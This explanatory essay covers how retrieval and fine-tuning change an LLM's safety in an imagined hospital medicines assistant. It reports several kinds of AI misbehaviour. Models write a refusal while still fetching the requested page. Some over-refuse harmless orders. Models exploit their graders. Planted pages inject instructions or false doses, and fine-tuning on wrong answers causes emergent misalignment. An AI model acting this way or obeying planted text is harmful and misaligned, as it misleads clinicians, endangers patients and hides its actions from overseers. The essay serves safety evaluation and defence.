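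In one of their experiments, they replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image, and the models failed to refuse almost as often as with the real tool. Using a tool seems to have mattered more here than what the tool returned. With retrieved documents, both the act of retrieval and the content of the text could have an effect.

Ordinary questions seem much less affected. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite questions that real users had asked chatbots. The share of answers containing information that someone could readily use to cause harm was 4.74 percent without web search and 4.41 percent with it. Few of these users were seeking harmful help, so the result suggests that the danger lies mainly in the rare harmful request.

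A hospital that uses an agent has to check what the model does as well as what it writes. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave models harmful requests that each included a web address, and recorded whether they fetched the page. Three closed models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, fetched it for 21 to 44 percent of the requests. Seven small open-weight models did so for 8 to 90 percent, and in about a third of those cases they also wrote a refusal, so someone who read only the answers would have missed the fetch. Fetching a page does little damage, but a mismatch between what the assistant writes and what it does would matter if it could also order medicines.

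A model's actions alone are also not enough to judge its safety. Mistral-7B fetched the fewest pages of the seven models because it usually answered from its own knowledge, yet 67 percent of its responses were harmful.

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, found that training a model to search left its ordinary refusals intact but made them easier to get around. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that when agents save and reuse their past work, retrieving harmless records of earlier tasks can turn a safe response into an unsafe one. The hospital should therefore test the effect of old conversations before adding them to the collection.

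### Who can change the documents

Anyone who can alter the documents a model retrieves can influence its answers, deliberately or carelessly, without access to the model itself. An altered document may contain a false statement, such as a wrong maximum dose, or text that the model treats as an instruction.

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in a different paper also called *SafeSearch*, measured this risk by adding one unreliable page to real search results. They tested 17 models on 300 harmless questions and counted how often the page produced the unsafe result it was designed to cause. GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe result 90.5 percent of the time with automatic search, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 4.6 percent of the time when it could choose its own searches. GPT-5 resisted every planted instruction when it chose its own searches, but false claims could still mislead it. This makes sense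 because a model can learn to ignore commands in a document but often can't tell that a plausible figure is wrong.

Web searches also return unreliable pages that nobody planted. In a separate check, Dong and colleagues asked an agent 1,000 health questions with and without web search. Its yes-or-no answer changed on 46 of them, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

### Protecting and testing the pipeline

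The hospital's best protection is to control its sources. It can keep the open web out of the collection, let only named pharmacists edit the rules, require a second person to approve each change, and record who changed what. This would stop most tampering and many careless errors, though harmless passages could still weaken the model's refusals.

Placing retrieved text between clear markers, and stating in the system prompt that commands inside it have no authority, helps against planted instructions. The prompt cannot also tell the model to distrust the doses in that text, because the assistant has to follow them. In Dong and colleagues' test, a general warning that pages might be unreliable barely helped, while a separate model that filtered the pages roughly halved the rate of unsafe results. The filter was GPT-4.1-mini, the same model that was easily misled when answering. It seems to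 have judged pages better when that was its only task.

Another simple measure is to repeat the user's request after the passages, so that the harmful part is close to where the answer begins. When Takehi and colleagues did this with their image tools, failures to refuse fell by 7.6 percent on average.

Answers need to be checked because checking the documents misses so much. When Zhan and colleagues removed documents judged unsafe, the rate of harmful answers from a 7B agent trained only for accuracy fell from 36.3 to 35.2 percent. Blocking unsafe searches lowered it to 31.1 percent. Training for both accuracy and safety cut it to 0.2 percent without making ordinary answers less accurate, but this requires fine-tuning the model. A hospital that prefers not to fine-tune can use a guard model to check the answer alongside the original request, and ordinary software to check the dose.

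The regression test has to run on the whole pipeline, with the real system prompt, search and documents. In an invented example, the unadapted model refuses 196 of 200 harmful requests (98 percent). The complete assistant refuses 130 (65 percent), abstains on 62 because no rule covers them, and answers 8. If the scorer counts abstentions as refusals, the assistant's refusal rate is recorded as 96 percent, and the drop is just within the hospital's limit of 2 percentage points.

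Those 62 abstentions depend on what the rulebook leaves out, and next month's revision could add the missing information. The team should repeat each request with a passage that contains the answer. If the assistant then answers 20 of them, it had abstained on those 20 only because the answer was missing, and the hospital needs a clearer instruction, a guard or a different model.

The team should also repeat the test when the collection changes substantially or when they switch to a newer model, which may not be safer. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), models received harmful texts as material for nine harmless tasks. GPT-5.2 produced harmful responses on an average of 3.2 tasks per text, compared with 1.9 for the much older GPT-4 Turbo.

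## Adapting by fine-tuning: what training teaches well and badly

In the invented hospital example, the model answered 15 questions incorrectly when given the right rule, but correctly when also given example answers. Suppose most of these questions required converting a dose per kilogram into millilitres of syrup. Fine-tuning teaches that kind of routine skill well, but it is much worse at teaching the rules themselves.

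### The procedure

1. Choose an open-weight model that the hospital's machines can run, and record its scores on the domain and regression tests.
2. Collect examples. Each pairs an input, in the form the assistant will really receive, with the answer a pharmacist would want. One skill may need a few hundred.
3. Hold some examples back, splitting them by rule and not by question. Otherwise two wordings of one question can end up on either side of the split.
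4. Pick the kind of training. Example answers suit a format or a routine skill, and graded answers suit work that pharmacists can judge more easily than they can write it.
5. Set the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and the maximum number of passes through the examples.
6. Score the held-out examples after every pass, stop when the score no longer improves, and keep the best version. Then run the locked domain questions and the regression test.

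Suitable learning rates vary, so most teams have to try a few values. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) used 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00003 for full fine-tuning of the same model.

### What the training loss rewards

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(token | question, earlier answer tokens; weights)

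The sum runs over the tokens of the example answer. Suppose the question is "What is the most tramadol an adult can have on a general ward?" and the pharmacist's answer is "300 mg in 24 hours (rule 12.3)". With invented probabilities, and treating each part as one token, training might do this:

| Part of the answer | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
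| 300 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| mg | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| in 24 hours | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| (rule 12.3) | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The total falls from about 8.1 to 0.3. The loss depends only on how probable the pharmacist's exact words are, so it is the same whether the model would otherwise have said 400 mg, 3,000 mg or "I don't know". Giving more probability to an equally correct answer in other words does not lower the loss.

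The loss also doesn't depend on whether the model reads 300 in a supplied passage or has memorised it. If the hospital wants a model that reads the dose from the passage, every training input should include the passage, and some passages should contain altered doses with matching answers, so that memorising does not work.

The loss may also explain why models pick up form quickly. Every example in the set ends with a unit and a rule number, so they all push the weights towards that format, while only the few examples about tramadol push them towards 300.

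In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ran an experiment that separated learning a fact from learning to respond to a request for it. They taught a small model the capitals of made-up countries in sentences like "The capital of X is Y". The model completed 99.5 percent of those sentences correctly, but gave none of the capitals when the request was a list entry ending in a colon. Training four times as long did not help. A second model saw other capitals in five kinds of request, not including the list entry, before it was taught the new ones. It gave 97.7 percent of the new capitals in the list, and still gave 64 percent when all the answers in the earlier practice were wrong. The model had evidently learned how to respond to a kind of request, and could apply this to facts it learned later.

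Classification seems to benefit in a similar way. When Tanwar and colleagues removed the directions that fine-tuning had added to a medical version of Qwen 2.5, its accuracy at classifying medical text fell from 92.4 to 76.8 percent. Its accuracy on MedQA's exam questions fell less, from 66.6 to 59.2 percent.

### Unfamiliar facts

Training a model on facts it does not know can make it worse at recalling the facts it does know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) provide the standard evidence in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sampled 170 answers to each factual question from Google's PaLM 2-S and classed the fact as unknown if none was right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

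The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. After five to ten passes it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and the unknown ones had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions had dropped. The researchers fitted this formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and u is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown facts, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0 to 38.8 percent.

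The most extreme case was a model trained only on unknown facts. On questions that the unadapted model reliably answered correctly, it scored 95.6 percent with early stopping and 55.8 percent after 50 passes through the training data. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training set. Gekhman and colleagues infer that the model learns to give answers that are not based on its existing knowledge.

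That result came from one model, now old, but *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists later studies that found the same effect in long answers and in individual claims. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained small Qwen models on invented people's birth years, death years, universities and subjects of study. When every example of one kind of fact was new, accuracy on familiar facts of that kind fell by more than half. The fall was much smaller when the training set kept some familiar examples of that kind. The models trained only on new examples gave less weight to the person's name in the question, and a few familiar examples late in training largely restored that weight.

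If the hospital's training examples included only doses that differ from the national ones, that would be close to the worst case, because every dose would be new to the model. Adding doses the model already knows should reduce the damage. Stopping training early should also help, but the model may then not have learned the local doses at all.

### Facts that work in only one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". A model trained on the invented fact that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" can complete that sentence, but cannot name the director when given the title. This is because minimising the loss made the title more probable after the name, but not the other way round. A model trained on "the general-ward maximum for tramadol is 300 mg" could likewise fail when a pharmacist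 asks which medicines have a maximum of 300 mg.

The same model usually succeeds when the fact is in its input. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either as training data or in its input. On Berglund and colleagues' reversals, the model scored near zero after fine-tuning and almost perfectly with the facts in its input. They also tested simple deductions with nonsense words, such as "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. The fine-tuned model did better than chance on these, but the model did much better with the statements in its input.

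The gap was sometimes narrower. When the facts formed a connected body of knowledge, the fine-tuned model got some reversals right, perhaps because other facts supported them. When the training data contained only one fact about a category, the model did poorly even with all the data in its prompt.

For the medicines assistant, the deductions matter more than the reversals. When the nurse asks about tramadol for a patient with poor kidney function, a model with rules 12.3 and 31.4 in its input can deduce that the limit is 150 mg. But a model that learned each rule separately in training may reproduce both correctly and still give the limit as 300 mg.

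Lampinen and colleagues' remedy is to have a model reason about the documents before fine-tuning. The model writes out rephrasings, reversals and inferences, and the developers add these to the training set. Fine-tuning then did about as well as having the model read the documents in its prompt, and sometimes better. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) handled reversals more mechanically, by training on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact.

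### Teaching facts with many versions of the text

Training on the documents alone often achieves little. In *ADEPT*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining a small Qwen3 model on a large collection of medical text. Its MedQA score rose from 48.39 to 48.45, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 62.57 to 59.44.

Small collections are harder still, because each fact may appear only once. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, worked with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in all. Training Llama 3 8B on the raw text made it worse at answering questions about them, and paraphrasing the text helped only slowly. Their own method, EntiGraph, has a language model list the people, places and concepts in a document, then write a new text about how each pair or group of three is related. Applied to the rulebook,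 it might produce a page on tramadol and kidney disease that brings rules 12.3 and 31.4 together. EntiGraph expanded the collection to 455 million tokens, 350 times its original size, with these results:

| System | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Unadapted model, closed-book | 39.5% |
| Trained on EntiGraph text, closed-book | 56.2% |
| Unadapted model with retrieval | 60.4% |
| Trained model with retrieval | 62.6% |

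Newer training methods can now teach a model the contents of a small collection well enough to beat retrieval. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) mixed generated documents with generated questions and explained answers. They trained two models of about 8 billion weights each on stories, medical records and company filings. The trained models beat retrieval in five of the six pairings of model and collection, by a relative 2.6 percent on average. Adding retrieval to the trained models increased the lead to 9.1 percent.

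Han and colleagues estimate that, to match retrieval, a model with 14 billion weights needs generated training text 102 times the length of the source, and one with 1.7 billion needs 813 times. If the same ratios held for a 40,000-token rulebook, that would be about 4 million and 33 million tokens. *It's All Training* (2026) warns that generated text can include claims absent from the source, which the trained model then learns. A hospital could afford to generate millions of tokens, but its pharmacists could not read the thousands of pages they would fill, so a wrong dose would be hard to find.

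The rules also change every month. O'Neill and colleagues tested a similar situation by teaching Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another. When training repeated a single statement of each fact, the final model answered 1 percent of questions about the earlier facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46 percent correctly. The unadapted model scored 91 percent, under more lenient marking, when given the fact in its prompt.

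How well the model retained an early fact depended on how the researchers taught the later ones. It answered about 46 percent of questions about the early fact correctly when they taught the later facts with varied examples, but only about 8 percent when they used repeated statements, regardless of how it had learned the early fact. An update that teaches new facts through repeated statements could therefore undo careful earlier training.

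### What is lost even when the facts are learned

A model that answers from its weights gives the reader no source passage to check. It can learn to write "rule 12.3" after a dose, but it generates both the dose and the rule number by predicting likely tokens, and can get either wrong. Software could check the answer against the rulebook, but if software can access the rulebook, the hospital could just as well put the relevant rule in the model's input.

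Fine-tuning also offers no clean way to change a single fact. After retraining on a new maximum dose, the model may still hold the old one. O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts on which the model failed every question after later training on repeated statements. The original statement of such a fact typically kept 69 percent of the increase in log-probability it had gained from the earlier training. They did not test replacing one value with another, but a model that gives the new dose in every test might likewise still produce the old one in response to an unusual wording.

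Training a model on a new fact can also damage its knowledge of other facts. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that this damage is uneven across a model's knowledge, so testing only the most closely related facts could miss it. LoRA doesn't solve the problem. The hospital can remove the added matrices, but the model then loses everything it learned from them, not only the tramadol rule.

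### Confidence and abstention

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but post-training tends to make them less so, even when accuracy improves. One cause is that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

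Further fine-tuning can shift confidence again, in an unpredictable direction. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared twelve confidence scores across six models and three datasets. One measure of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones (1 is perfect) dropped by as much as 0.29 between one training pass and the next. Results also differed between random seeds. If the hospital sends low-confidence answers to a pharmacist, it has to set the threshold again after every training run.

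Fine-tuning can also directly teach a model to abstain. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown questions in their half-unknown training set with "I don't know". Without this change, the model got 43% of test questions right and 57% wrong. With it, the model got about 36% right and 22% wrong, and abstained on the other 41%. Training for 50 passes no longer reduced its accuracy on the questions it answered.

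The medicines assistant's training set needs examples in which the supplied passage is related to the question but not sufficient to answer it, and the correct response is to give the pharmacist's phone extension. Some of these examples should be about medicines the model knows well, because it has to abstain with those too.

### Training on graded answers: HuatuoGPT-3

Reinforcement learning appeals to hospitals mainly because a grader can score an overdose differently from a harmless rewording, while the supervised loss does not distinguish between them. *HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed recent example in medicine.

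The training set had 20,000 questions. Half were multiple-choice medical questions, and the model earned a reward for choosing the right option. The other half were open questions based on published case reports. Each open question came with a list of clinical points, and a grader model scored how many of them the answer covered. As in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote eight answers to every question and learned from their scores.

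Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already writes some of the time. In an experiment with a made-up drug, "AHA-Medicine", a model that learned from rewards alone never named the drug, because nothing led it to write the name even once. Reinforcement learning would be just as unlikely to find an arbitrary local rule number.

Their solution adds one answer from a stronger "teacher" model to the group, and drops it once one of the model's own answers scores as high. It also strengthens the learning signal from words in the teacher's answer to which the model assigns a low probability. The methods in the table all started from the same Qwen3 model, which has 8 billion weights and had no training beyond pretraining. Those that used a teacher used DeepSeek-V3.2.

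| Test | Before | Rewards only | Example answers, then rewards | Temporary teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 22.1 | 59.8 | 64.5 | 67.2 |
| Medbullets, exam questions | 30.7 | 48.1 | 63.5 | 65.2 |
| MedXpertQA, harder exam questions | 11.7 | 20.0 | 22.5 | 25.9 |

The temporary teacher helps, but most of the improvement on HealthBench came from rewards alone. The three methods ranked in the same order in a smaller trial on Chinese legal tests.

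The researchers then trained a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, on more data. Its score on HealthBench Professional rose from 33.3 to 71.4, above the 62.5 scored by GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's frontier models. On MedXpertQA, its score rose only from 40.8 to 48.1, while GPT-6 Astra scored 64.4. Training seems to have changed how the model answers far more than it changed its medical knowledge.

The large gain should also be discounted somewhat, because the model trained on checklists of clinical points and HealthBench Professional scores answers with the same kind of checklist. Farrow and colleagues found that this benchmark barely distinguished sound answers from ones with an inserted clinical error, so a score of 71.4 is little evidence that the doses are right. Chen and colleagues caution that a model may learn to exploit its grader and that HuatuoGPT-3 is not for clinical use without rigorous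 validation. If the hospital tried this method, its grader should subtract points for wrong doses, as Zhu and colleagues' grader did for wrong statements.

### Where fine-tuning is the right tool

Rewards are most useful where experts can recognise good work but cannot write a rule for it. Pharmacists might agree on which of two handover notes a night nurse would find clearer, yet struggle to explain why in a system prompt. Developers can train the model directly on these judgements.

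Fine-tuning also suits high-volume work with a fixed format. In an invented example, the hospital sorts 30,000 free-text incident reports a month into fourteen error categories, and the prompt needs 3,000 tokens of definitions and examples to do it well. The model would then process 90 million tokens of instructions a month. A fine-tuned model that needs only a 100-token instruction would process 3 million. The saving grows with the number of reports, while the cost of training stays the same.

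A small model may then be enough, and the hospital can run it on its own machines, which keeps patient data in the building. The smaller HuatuoGPT-3 has 9 billion weights, few enough to run on a single good graphics card, and training raised its score on HealthBench Professional from 31.9 to 68.3. Sorting incident reports is a narrower job than answering clinicians' questions, and easier to check, because two pharmacists can label a few hundred reports and compare the results. The categories also rarely change, so the hospital would not have to retrain the model every month, as it would for its prescribing rules.

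## What domain fine-tuning does to earlier behaviour

Fine-tuning the hospital's model to sort incident reports could make it more willing to explain how to steal opioids, even if none of the thousands of reports it trains on contains a harmful request. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safety training, though less than harmful data does. Later studies measured this effect in particular fields, with conflicting results.

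### Why behaviour changes where nobody trained it

The training loss covers only the domain examples. The refusals that the unadapted model used to give appear nowhere in the sum, so training neither rewards the model for keeping them nor penalises it for losing them. But the same weights produce both kinds of answer. For one small training step, the effect on refusals is roughly

change in refusal loss ≈ −η (r · d)

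The refusal loss is the loss the model would have on a set of correct refusals, and η is the learning rate. The lists r and d record how steeply the refusal loss and the domain loss rise as each weight increases. If the lists mostly agree, r · d is positive and the domain training also strengthens refusals, but if they conflict, the training weakens refusals. Researchers call this weakening of earlier behaviour "forgetting". Training computes only d, so the team needs a separate test to tell which is happening.

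Refusals are especially fragile because they depend so much on how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training often acts mainly on the first few tokens. Suppose someone asks the unadapted model how to take opioids from the ward unnoticed. With invented figures, it opens with words like "I can't" 98 percent of the time, and then completes the refusal 99 percent of the time. After any other opening, it refuses only 10 percent of the time. Its overall refusal rate is

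0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.10 ≈ 0.97

The hospital then trains it on pharmacists' answers that all open with a dose. If this makes the model open with a refusal only 70 percent of the time, and changes nothing later in the answer, the rate becomes

0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.10 ≈ 0.72

Not every model has to be this fragile. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that changing the order of safety training made the effect extend much further into the answer.

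The content of the training data also matters. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on two public sets of harmless questions and answers, then repeated the training with the model's own answers to the same questions. Training on its own answers did far less damage, probably because the model already assigned them a high probability and training had little to change. Fraser and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the most damaging of the harmless examples were those with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats. The pharmacists' answers would be new to the model and written in a clipped, list-like format, so they could do more damage than their harmless content suggests.

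### What medical, legal and financial training did

Liu and colleagues tested two medical models and the general Qwen3 models they were built from. On a safety scale from 1 to 10, AI judges gave the 8-billion-parameter model 5.60 before medical training and 4.50 after it, and the 32-billion-parameter model 6.40 before and 4.85 after. By the third turn of a conversation, both medical models scored below 4. Three people also scored a sample of answers from all the models, and 76.5 percent of the AI judges' scores were within two points of theirs, which is adequate for comparing averages. But both medical models belong to the II-Medical family, so the result is weak evidence about medical training in general.

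*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful orders, such as ignoring a sounding emergency alarm. The medical model violated medical ethics less often in 7 of the 14 pairs, and the average difference was well within the range expected by chance. The UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion weights but safer at 27 billion.

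This doesn't show that medical training is harmless, because many of the models were already weak on safety before it. Most of the medical models came from the Llama family, whose models violated medical ethics in 80.7 percent of cases on average. The results also depend on the test used. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) found weakened safety in specialist models for code and mathematics, but judged a newer 4-billion-parameter MedGemma to be still well aligned.

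Paramkusham trained the models instead of downloading finished ones, so the results can be compared across fields. The 216 runs covered three small models, three fields, clean and deliberately altered data, and four training methods. The table shows the share of 200 harmful requests that each model failed to refuse, before and after ordinary LoRA training on clean data.

| Model | Before | Healthcare | Law | Finance |
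|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| TinyLlama 1B | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

TinyLlama refused no requests even before fine-tuning, so the test could not detect a loss of refusals. For the other two models, the rate of failing to refuse rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points across clean and disturbed data. An earlier version of the paper had reported that the legally trained Llama failed to refuse about 70 percent of requests. That figure fell to 10.2 percent once the scorer recognised refusals typed with curly apostrophes.

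Paramkusham also tried three methods of protecting refusals, none of which helped Gemma or Llama on average. Training on pairs of better and worse answers had no effect, because the model barely learned to tell the better answer from the worse one. Adding a separately trained safety adapter raised failures to refuse by 1.3 points, and mixing safety dialogues into the domain data raised them by 9.6. Most of those dialogues contained helpful answers rather than refusals, and training on them alone raised Gemma's failures from 1.5 to 24.5 percent. The results therefore reflect that data more than the methods.

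### How much of the disagreement is noise

Fraser and colleagues made 150 fine-tuned versions of two small models, a Llama and a Mistral, varying the data, the random seed and the number of training passes. They tested each version on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning increased compliance for every combination of model and public dataset, but the size of the increase depended on details most developers would ignore. After four passes through the same data, one model complied with 73 to 82 percent of the requests, depending on the seed. More random word selection when answering made the Llama versions less safe on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral versions.

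A spread of nine points is much larger than Paramkusham's average rise of 3.3 points. Gemma's rise after healthcare training is probably real, since it was about three times the standard deviation between seeds. Llama's rise of 4.8 points was barely larger than its standard deviation of 4.0. Still, failures to refuse rose in 11 of the 12 combinations for these two models, so the direction of the change is more certain than the size of any one rise.

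The same uncertainty applies to the medical models that improved or got worse in Nakao and Takemoto's test. Each is the result of one training run, and another run of the same recipe might have had the opposite effect. This matters a great deal to a hospital that trains its own model, because each retraining could turn out differently. A hospital that downloads II-Medical doesn't have this problem, because it gets the exact model that Liu and colleagues tested.

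Fine-tuning through a vendor's service may have a different effect. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI, the model became less likely to comply with unsafe requests. They attributed this to safeguards OpenAI had added.

### When the training answers are wrong

The domain training described so far mostly used sound answers. Training on wrong answers can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also behaves badly on subjects unrelated to its training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set. Models trained on wrong answers gave malicious or illegal advice on unrelated subjects. One trained on bad car maintenance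 advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Correct answers did not cause emergent misalignment, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong ones.

Rates of misalignment after fine-tuning depend heavily on the model and the test. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open-weight models on reckless medical advice and had them complete 240 neutral sentences about subjects such as trust and power. All 12 became more misaligned, whereas training on insecure code consistently had this effect in only two. The test may explain part of the difference, because its questions about harm are close to reckless medical advice. Seven of the 12 models trained on the medical advice also became less truthful. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier experiment with bad medical data in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3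 model gave misaligned answers about 42 percent of the time and an 8-billion-parameter one did so 0 to 9 percent of the time. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure to fine-tune eight models on 13 training sets. Their score is 0 if fine-tuning changed nothing and 1 if the model became as bad as it could be. Ministral 3 14B averaged 0.565 and Qwen3.8 27B only 0.001, perhaps because LoRA reaches less of that model's unusual design. For 12 of the training sets, they also trained each model on the same prompts with sound answers, and the scores stayed near zero.

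Emergent misalignment is therefore a different failure from the loss of refusals. A model with weakened refusals helps people who ask for something harmful, whereas one with emergent misalignment may offer harm to someone who asked an innocent question. A hospital that fine-tunes on well-checked answers mainly has to worry about weakened refusals.

A pharmacy does have to check its old replies before training a model on them. Wang and colleagues found that mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers in the training data were subtly wrong. A pharmacy's replies could plausibly contain many faults, since specialists had to correct or complete most of the exchanges in Wu and colleagues' study. Honest human mistakes may be less dangerous than errors that a model wrote on request. When Wang and colleagues trained on ordinary human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only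 if the trained model was also somewhat incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to play a character. Pretraining text contains many people who give bad advice, and imitating one of them is an easy way for the model to make bad advice more probable. The model then picks up the character's other habits too. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that was strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

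Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open-weight models. Training on the human-written villain stories that activated these patterns did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers generated from the same stories did. Other results also complicate the idea of a single villain persona. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some misaligned models give harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct.

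Another explanation bears directly on local prescribing rules. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained Qwen3.6 27B on answers that were false but contained nothing harmful. The model gave misaligned responses to unrelated questions 4 percent of the time after training on nearly correct mathematics answers, and over 60 percent of the time after training on the most absurd ones. Its general skills barely changed. The researchers then taught the model false versions of 12 recent news facts, one at a time. Misalignment was usually highest when the model stated the false version while its internal state still favoured the true one. For 11 of the 12 facts, misalignment was lower when the training text described a coherent world in which the false version was true than when the text came from a model simply told to assert it.

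Training a model on a hospital's own dose limit can resemble training it on a false fact if its earlier training data often gave a different limit. If the national maximum is 400 mg, for example, the training answer "the maximum is 300 mg" contradicts it. The answer "this hospital's limit on general wards is 300 mg, below the national maximum" avoids the contradiction and should be safer, though Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test local rules. Passing a harmful-content filter would not show that the training answers are safe, since neither of the two filters they tried flagged more than 2.2 percent of any false-fact training set.

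### Losses that refusal tests miss

Zhu and colleagues' medical model became worse at following instructions, and other studies have found losses in other general skills. Paramkusham also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into fluent but false answers. Gemma's score fell from 53.1 to 46.2 after healthcare training and to 47.5 after finance training, while Llama gained about 2 points from law and finance training. Liu and colleagues found that medical models as a group did worse than general models of similar size even on Japan's medical licensing exam.

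Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on science questions, mathematics and instruction-following after training on bad data. Six changed by less than 2 points on average. Ministral's average fell by 6.7 points, so some of its apparent misconduct may have been incompetence. The share of coherent answers fell in every model. In Qwen3 8B it fell by 26.5 points, even though the model's average on the three skill tests rose by a point. Training on sound answers may do less damage, but the Qwen3 8B result shows why the regression test should include free-form answers as well as questions with a fixed solution.

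Fine-tuning can weaken abstention for the same reason it can weaken refusal. If every training example contains an answer, nothing in the loss favours saying that no rule applies. Gekhman and colleagues' model gave far fewer wrong answers once its training set included "I don't know" as a response. The medical comparisons above counted refusals and correct answers but not abstentions, so the hospital has to measure its own model's abstention rate.

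A fine-tuned model can also start refusing too much. When Nakao and Takemoto used the prompt to remind their least safe models to act responsibly, the small MedGemma went from refusing 7.0 percent of harmless orders to refusing 96.3 percent. This is another reason to include harmless requests in the regression test.

### Refusals that ought to go

A clinician could object that losing some refusals is an improvement. A nurse treating an overdose needs to know what dose of paracetamol damages the liver. A general model might refuse to answer because the same question could come from someone planning suicide.

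The objection is partly right about the usual tests. Fraser and colleagues used one with ten requests in each of 44 categories, and it counts medical, legal and financial advice as unsafe. If a medical assistant began to answer ten requests for medical advice that it used to refuse, its measured rate of unsafe answers would rise by 10/440, or about 2.3 percentage points, which alone would exceed the hospital's limit of 2 points.

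But the objection does not explain the losses in Liu and colleagues' study, where the requests broke the Japan Medical Association's guidelines on matters such as consent and confidentiality. Clinicians also don't need a robot that will steal controlled drugs, though some of Nakao and Takemoto's orders are more ambiguous. A patient's doctor could have a good reason to order more oxygen from a life-support machine, for example, and orders to adjust devices were among those that models obeyed most often.

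Fine-tuning is also a crude way to remove unwanted refusals, because training a model to open with a direct answer can weaken the refusals it should keep. Telling the model in the system prompt that its users are clinical staff may be enough to get frank answers about overdoses, and the hospital can test that before fine-tuning.

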